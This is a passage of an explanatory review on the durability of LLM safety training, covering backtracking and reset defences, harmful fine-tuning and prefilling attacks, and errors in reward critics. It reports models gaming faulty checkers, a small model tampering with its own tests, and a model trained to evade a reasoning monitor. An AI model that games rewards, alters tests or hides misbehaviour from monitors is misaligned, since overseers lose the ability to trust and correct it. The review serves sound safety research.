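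A suppressed behaviour can persist without appearing in answers to general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them as Python strings. When they instead mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions but reached 22.3% with the formatting instruction. He and colleagues don't report a test with such a cue, so some of the misalignment may have survived in answers that resemble code.

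The length of the training answers can also distort these measurements. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained most of the effect. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and correct them again. He and colleagues retrained all their models on the same insecure code, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact rates.

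### Protecting backtracking during fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can also change how the later training works. For BSAFE, the earlier backtracking method, Sel and colleagues proposed controlled fine-tuning, which uses the model's own tendency to backtrack to decide which new tokens it should learn. At each token, training maximises

$$\alpha_t \sum_{b \in B} \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-\alpha_t)\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

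where $B$ is the set of backtracking tokens and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. In the experiment, $\alpha_t$ was 1 wherever the frozen copy gave the backtracking tokens a combined probability above 1%, and 0 elsewhere. When it is 0, the model learns the customer's next token as usual. When it is 1, that token drops out of the loss and the model practises backtracking instead. The result is a loss mask that needs no separate classifier.

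The formula also pushes the model to backtrack more, although Sel and colleagues describe it as limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The sum covers only backtracking tokens, so it increases whenever their probability rises, even above the original level. If the frozen copy gives these tokens a probability of 2%, training pushes the model's probability weakly but steadily towards 100%. The model might therefore start to retract harmless text, but Sel and colleagues did not measure this after the training.

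A Gemma 2 9B model with BSAFE training was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples for 25 passes. The comparison was Qi and colleagues' constrained fine-tuning, which keeps only the first few tokens of an answer close to the original model. The table gives the attack success rates afterwards.

| Test | Constrained (first tokens) | Controlled (backtracking tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Sel and colleagues' 100 cases, no prefilling | 0% | 0% |
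| Sel and colleagues' 100 cases, prefilling | 28% | 12% |
| HEx-PHI, no prefilling | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| HEx-PHI, prefilling | 80.3% | 7.7% |

Before this fine-tuning, prefilling had succeeded in 9% of the 100 cases and 5.7% of the HEx-PHI requests, so controlled fine-tuning preserved most of the protection. Both methods work when the model begins its own answer, but protecting the opening does little when an attacker writes it. The experiment doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, so we can't tell how quickly backtracking would disappear without protection. The method also works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use this loss, which an attacker with a downloaded copy would not do.

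### How quickly other safety training wears off

Harmless fine-tuning can quickly undo supervised recovery training. For *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma 2 9B model trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse partway through harmful answers, and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. After about 50 updates, its refusal rate with 100 tokens of harmful prefilling fell from 90% to 10%. They also fine-tuned the standard Gemma 2 9B model, without recovery training, on the same data. After 1,000 updates, their classifier of internal activations still caught over 99% of these attacks. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore leave a model's internal signs of harm largely intact, but software outside the model has to act on them.

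Preference training greatly improved the reset token, but its effects do not reliably survive further training either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO began with an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate to 67.0%, and fine-tuning on 5,000 raised it to 67.9%. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used classifiers of internal activations to guide safety training and found that the resulting safety did not survive fine-tuning on 400 conversations, even when all were harmless.

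Keeping a penalty in place during later training may not keep the behaviour suppressed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on changes to internal features linked to emergent misalignment. Even when the penalty was strong, misaligned behaviour gradually returned over further passes through the data because the model learned other ways to produce it. A penalty on listed violations could fail similarly if the model learns a form of the same fault that the list doesn't cover.

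*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found an exception in models that had learnt good behaviour during pretraining, when a model first learns language from a large body of text. Later fine-tuning on harmless tasks did not undo the effect. This suggests that whether a behaviour lasts can depend on when the model learns it as well as how, but masking and penalising normally come after pretraining.

Deliberate attacks can also last much longer than researchers' usual tests. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences against harmful fine-tuning to four downloadable models. They then trained each model on 9,000 harmful answers for 3,375 updates, at three learning rates. By comparison, He and colleagues' longest retraining of GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code lasted about 140 updates, although each update used more examples.

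All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527 at the end, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected version. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence prepares a model for a limited attack, such as a small change to its parameters or a short burst of harmful training, and that an attacker can continue past that limit.

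One combination did hold up. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr-7B model below 0.07 throughout, but even before the attack, it had cut the model's accuracy on general test questions from 66.4% to 42.5%.

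## What does the method cost, and how far does it depend on the critic?

Backtracking reduces a model's ordinary ability far less than the defence that protected Zephyr-7B. The main burdens of running it are extra waiting time and the software needed to hide deleted text. Its safety depends on a critic that can be wrong.

### Effects on ordinary ability

Sel and colleagues tested two of their five models on general knowledge (MMLU), complex reasoning (BBH), school-level mathematics (GSM8K) and advanced mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

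| Test | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 2 9B, BSAFE+ | Gemma 2 9B, full method | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B, BSAFE+ | Llama 3 8B, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BBH | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 66.4 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| MATH | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 49.9 |

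The full method changed no score by more than 0.3 points. But these tests can miss a loss of quality. Mathematics scores also held steady under BSAFE, while chat answers got much worse. BSAFE+ largely avoided this decline, but Sel and colleagues don't report the quality of chat answers after reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the older reset token on MT-Bench, which scores answers in multi-turn conversations out of 10. After supervised and preference training, Llama scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without, while Gemma scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without, so the results show no consistent drop in quality.

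Reinforcement learning can do more damage when it goes wrong, as GRPO did on Qwen3-4B. PEARL, which adds unsafe starting points, did less damage. He and colleagues used it to suppress the harmful answers of the insecure-code version of GPT-OSS-20B. The resulting model got 53.3% of unrelated exam questions right, compared with 55.2% for the original model. When the questions came with a misleading hint, it got 33.9% right, compared with 39.8%. Ordinary supervised correction lowered accuracy more than PEARL did.

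### Training and waiting time

Sel and colleagues used 800 GPU hours to train each model, about 250 for supervised training and 550 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved results mainly on plain harmful requests.

Once the model is in use, most of the overhead comes from retractions. Stating how many tokens to delete, instead of copying the passage as BSAFE does, saved an average of 68.3 tokens per corrected answer with BSAFE+ models and 72.6 with fully trained ones. Sel and colleagues put the saving at 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on hosted models and 5 to 10 seconds on users' own devices. Those times imply that a hosted model writes only 20 to 30 tokens a second, so a faster service would save less time. The short command was also slightly safer. With identical data, 14% to 17% of harmful requests succeeded with BSAFE+, compared with 17% to 22% with BSAFE's format.

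These savings also indicate roughly how much text the model deletes. When Sel and colleagues replayed the same corrections in BSAFE's format, each grew by 75 to 79 tokens on average. Both formats need about two special tokens, so the deleted passages were probably about that long. At 25 tokens a second, the user still waits about three seconds while the model writes each one.

Zhang and colleagues measured the delay from resets by running Llama on one H100 GPU with software that imitates a live service. On harmful prompts, the first useful token arrived about a second later on average, and throughput fell by about 12%, measured in useful tokens per second. Half the answers contained a reset, so a user whose answer was reset would have waited roughly two seconds longer. On ordinary conversations, throughput hardly changed and the extra delay was small.

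Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this drawback. The change divides the odds of a reset by about 150 at every position, yet the model stayed about as safe, so most of the prevented resets were probably unnecessary.

At a sampling temperature of 1, the resetting models were also safer with one attempt than the baselines were when they wrote two answers and a classifier picked the safer one.

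### Hiding the deleted text

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, but the model can only retract a passage after writing it. The software therefore has to hold back the most recent tokens in a buffer. Sel and colleagues say that a small buffer is enough for nearly real-time correction, but don't specify its size.

To hide a violation of $X$ tokens, the buffer must hold at least $X + 2$, because the retraction signal takes up two more. If a violation is 75 tokens long and the buffer holds 40, the user will have seen 37 tokens of the violation when the retraction signal arrives. A buffer of 100 tokens would hide the whole passage, but at 25 tokens a second, every answer would start four seconds late, including the great majority that contain no violation. After that, the text would appear at its normal speed.

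A reset is harder to hide, because it can delete an answer from its first word. Zhang and colleagues' procedure looks for the reset token once the model has finished and returns only the text after it. A service that worked this way could not display answers as the model writes them. The one-second delay they measured ends at the model's first useful token, so it doesn't include the wait for the complete answer. A service could instead display everything and delete passages later, but by then the user may have read them, and a voice assistant can't delete what it has already said.

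Developers who release a model's weights could include the output software that carries out its delete commands, but they couldn't force anyone to use it. Without that software, the model would still write the violation, and an ordinary chat program couldn't carry out a command to delete 40 tokens. It might print the command, or drop it and show the offensive sentence followed by its replacement. This can happen even when nobody is attacking the model. The published attack success rates would no longer apply, since most of the protection comes from deletion.

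### Needless retractions and refusals

Sel and colleagues' reward discourages the model from retracting harmless text and from refusing harmless requests, but they don't report how often the trained models do either. The stable benchmark scores suggest that needless retractions are rare in mathematics and exam questions. They are weak evidence about harmless questions that sound dangerous, where mistakes are more likely.

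Llama sometimes refused a harmful request, reset and refused again. This may be because none of the preference pairs that Zhang and colleagues used for their reset token discouraged a reset between two safe replies. They mention adding pairs that do this but did not try it.

Zhang and colleagues tested Self-ReSET directly for over-refusal using XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. They report that their method made models safer without making them overcautious. The risk is real, though, because needless refusals rose in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

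### How accurate is the critic?

Sel and colleagues tested their critic on 100 prompts and answers they had written, with violations that varied in severity and location. They ran three versions of the critic's instructions three times each on every case. Accuracy was 97.6%, 97.6% and 98.0%, so the wording made little difference.

Of the 100 cases, 43 are high severity, 38 medium and 19 low, so apparently none are clean answers. If so, the test measures how often the critic catches a violation but not how often it flags harmless text. Late in training, most of the answers the critic reads are clean. Suppose 2% of answers contain a violation, and the critic catches 98% of those but also flags 2% of the clean answers. Half of its flags would then be false alarms, and GRPO would penalise those clean answers heavily, as it does any lone low score in a group.

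The examples in the critic's instructions include some mild violations, which makes false alarms about harmless generalisations more likely. One example is a claim that old phones and batteries can usually go in the regular trash. Another is a suggestion that Lunar New Year celebrations in the Philippines are less traditional because people there are more relaxed about rituals.

Developers could test the critic better by running it on each BSAFE+ answer with and without the inserted violation, and counting misses and false alarms in each category.

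Sel and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with a weaker critic, Llama 3 8B, which scored 82.0% on the same 100 cases. The resulting models gave unsafe answers to 2% to 4% of harmful requests, compared with 1% to 2% with the stronger critic and 14% to 17% after BSAFE+ alone. Under middle filling, the success rate was 3% to 7% with either critic, as expected, because supervised training had already produced the improvement on that test.

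A simple calculation shows why the weaker critic might do so little harm. Let $m$ be the share of violations the critic misses and $f$ the share of clean answers it wrongly flags. With a reward of +1 for an answer that seems clean and −1 for one that seems to contain a violation, the average gap between a clean answer and a violation left in place is

$$(1 - 2f) - (2m - 1) = 2(1 - m - f)$$

With no false alarms, the gap is 1.96 for a critic that misses 2% of violations and 1.64 for one that misses 18%. The weaker critic still pushes the model in the right direction, but its signal is about a sixth smaller. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, includes the same factor, $1 - m - f$. But the calculation assumes that the critic's mistakes are random.

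### Random mistakes and blind spots

A critic that misses 2% of violations might miss a random 2% of every kind, or it might miss every sexist remark phrased as a compliment and catch everything else. Both critics would score 98% on a test in which such compliments make up 2% of the violations, but training with them would produce very different models.

Suppose all four answers in a group contain a violation, and only one is a sexist compliment. A critic that misses sexist compliments gives that answer +1 and the others −1, so the compliment has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely. As the model writes more of these compliments, the critic misses a growing share of all violations, even though the critic hasn't changed. The penalty on known patterns can't correct this, because it relies on the same critic to detect violations.

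In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference on arithmetic, where a program can determine the right answer. They deliberately added faults to the program that rewarded the model. Random mistakes slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached only 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the word was "python", the model learnt to write code followed by made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

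The harm from a faulty checker depended mainly on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to accompany correct answers. The checker's initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. One checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Another accepted them in only one direction, so it made fewer errors at first, but the model trained with it ended up worse. For a safety critic, the greatest danger is probably failing to catch violations that the model already writes fairly often.

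Language models used as judges have weaknesses of this kind. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as correct. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. An empty answer contains no violation, so a safety critic also has to check that answers are useful, as Sel and colleagues' instructions partly require.

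Gupta and Joshi also report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Sel and colleagues' 82% critic did better than this pattern suggests, but its score may measure only the share of violations it catches, and the tasks were different. A score measured before training can also become outdated. In tests outside reinforcement learning, one type of checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

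The result with the weaker critic, Llama 3 8B, is some evidence that this critic had no large blind spot. If it had consistently missed a common kind of violation, the model could have learnt to produce that kind, and the attack success rate should have risen by more than a point or two. But Sel and colleagues don't name the judge that scored these attacks, and a judge with the same blind spot would have missed the same violations.

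### Checking the results with other judges

He and colleagues dealt with this problem more carefully. They used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward when suppressing the insecure-code model's harmful answers, so they had three other models judge the results as well. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after retraining on 18,000 insecure-code examples. GRPO and PEARL both began with supervised fine-tuning.

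| Judge | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.82% | 6.28% | 1.67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.28% | 6.50% | 0.50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.12% | 13.25% | 0.13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 13.28% | 9.52% | 0.25% |

All four judges rank the methods in the same order, but they give different misalignment rates. Before retraining, Nemotron rated 13.0% of the model's answers as misaligned, while the two Qwen judges rated 1.1% and 1.4% as misaligned. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than any single percentage.

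He et al. also trained with PEARL using two other reward models, Nemotron and Qwen3-30B, and kept GPT-4o-mini for the evaluation. The share of misaligned answers was at most 0.25%, or about two in 800, at every stage of retraining. If the model had only learnt to score well with its reward model, it would probably have done worse when a different model evaluated it.

Judges can still miss the same problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges would. He et al. acknowledge that automatic judges may be less reliable when the behaviour is subtle or depends on context.

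### Reducing the risk

Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to help models that would otherwise have stopped improving too early, but preventing a collapse required it every other step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker and learnt to combine it with correct answers. Safety training has no perfect checker, so a stronger model or human reviewers would have to take its place.

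Developers can also retrain the critic on the mistakes they find. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, this prevented all eight collapses caused by a judge accepting bad answers. But a new search found short pieces of text that fooled the retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

Another approach identifies a pattern in the model's internal activations that is linked to taking shortcuts, then reduces the advantage of answers that show it during training. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the cheating rate of Phi-4-mini, a small model that could tamper with its own tests, from 99.9% to 24.9%. Suppressing the same pattern only while the trained model was answering cut the rate to 72.3%.

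The model can learn to evade any such signal, as it can any other detector. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warn in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training against a detector can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse this effect, starting with a Qwen model trained to pass programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the model's cheating. In one version of the method, further training to make the reasoning easier to monitor made cheating much less common, and the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating that remained. But it also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the attempts that involved no cheating.
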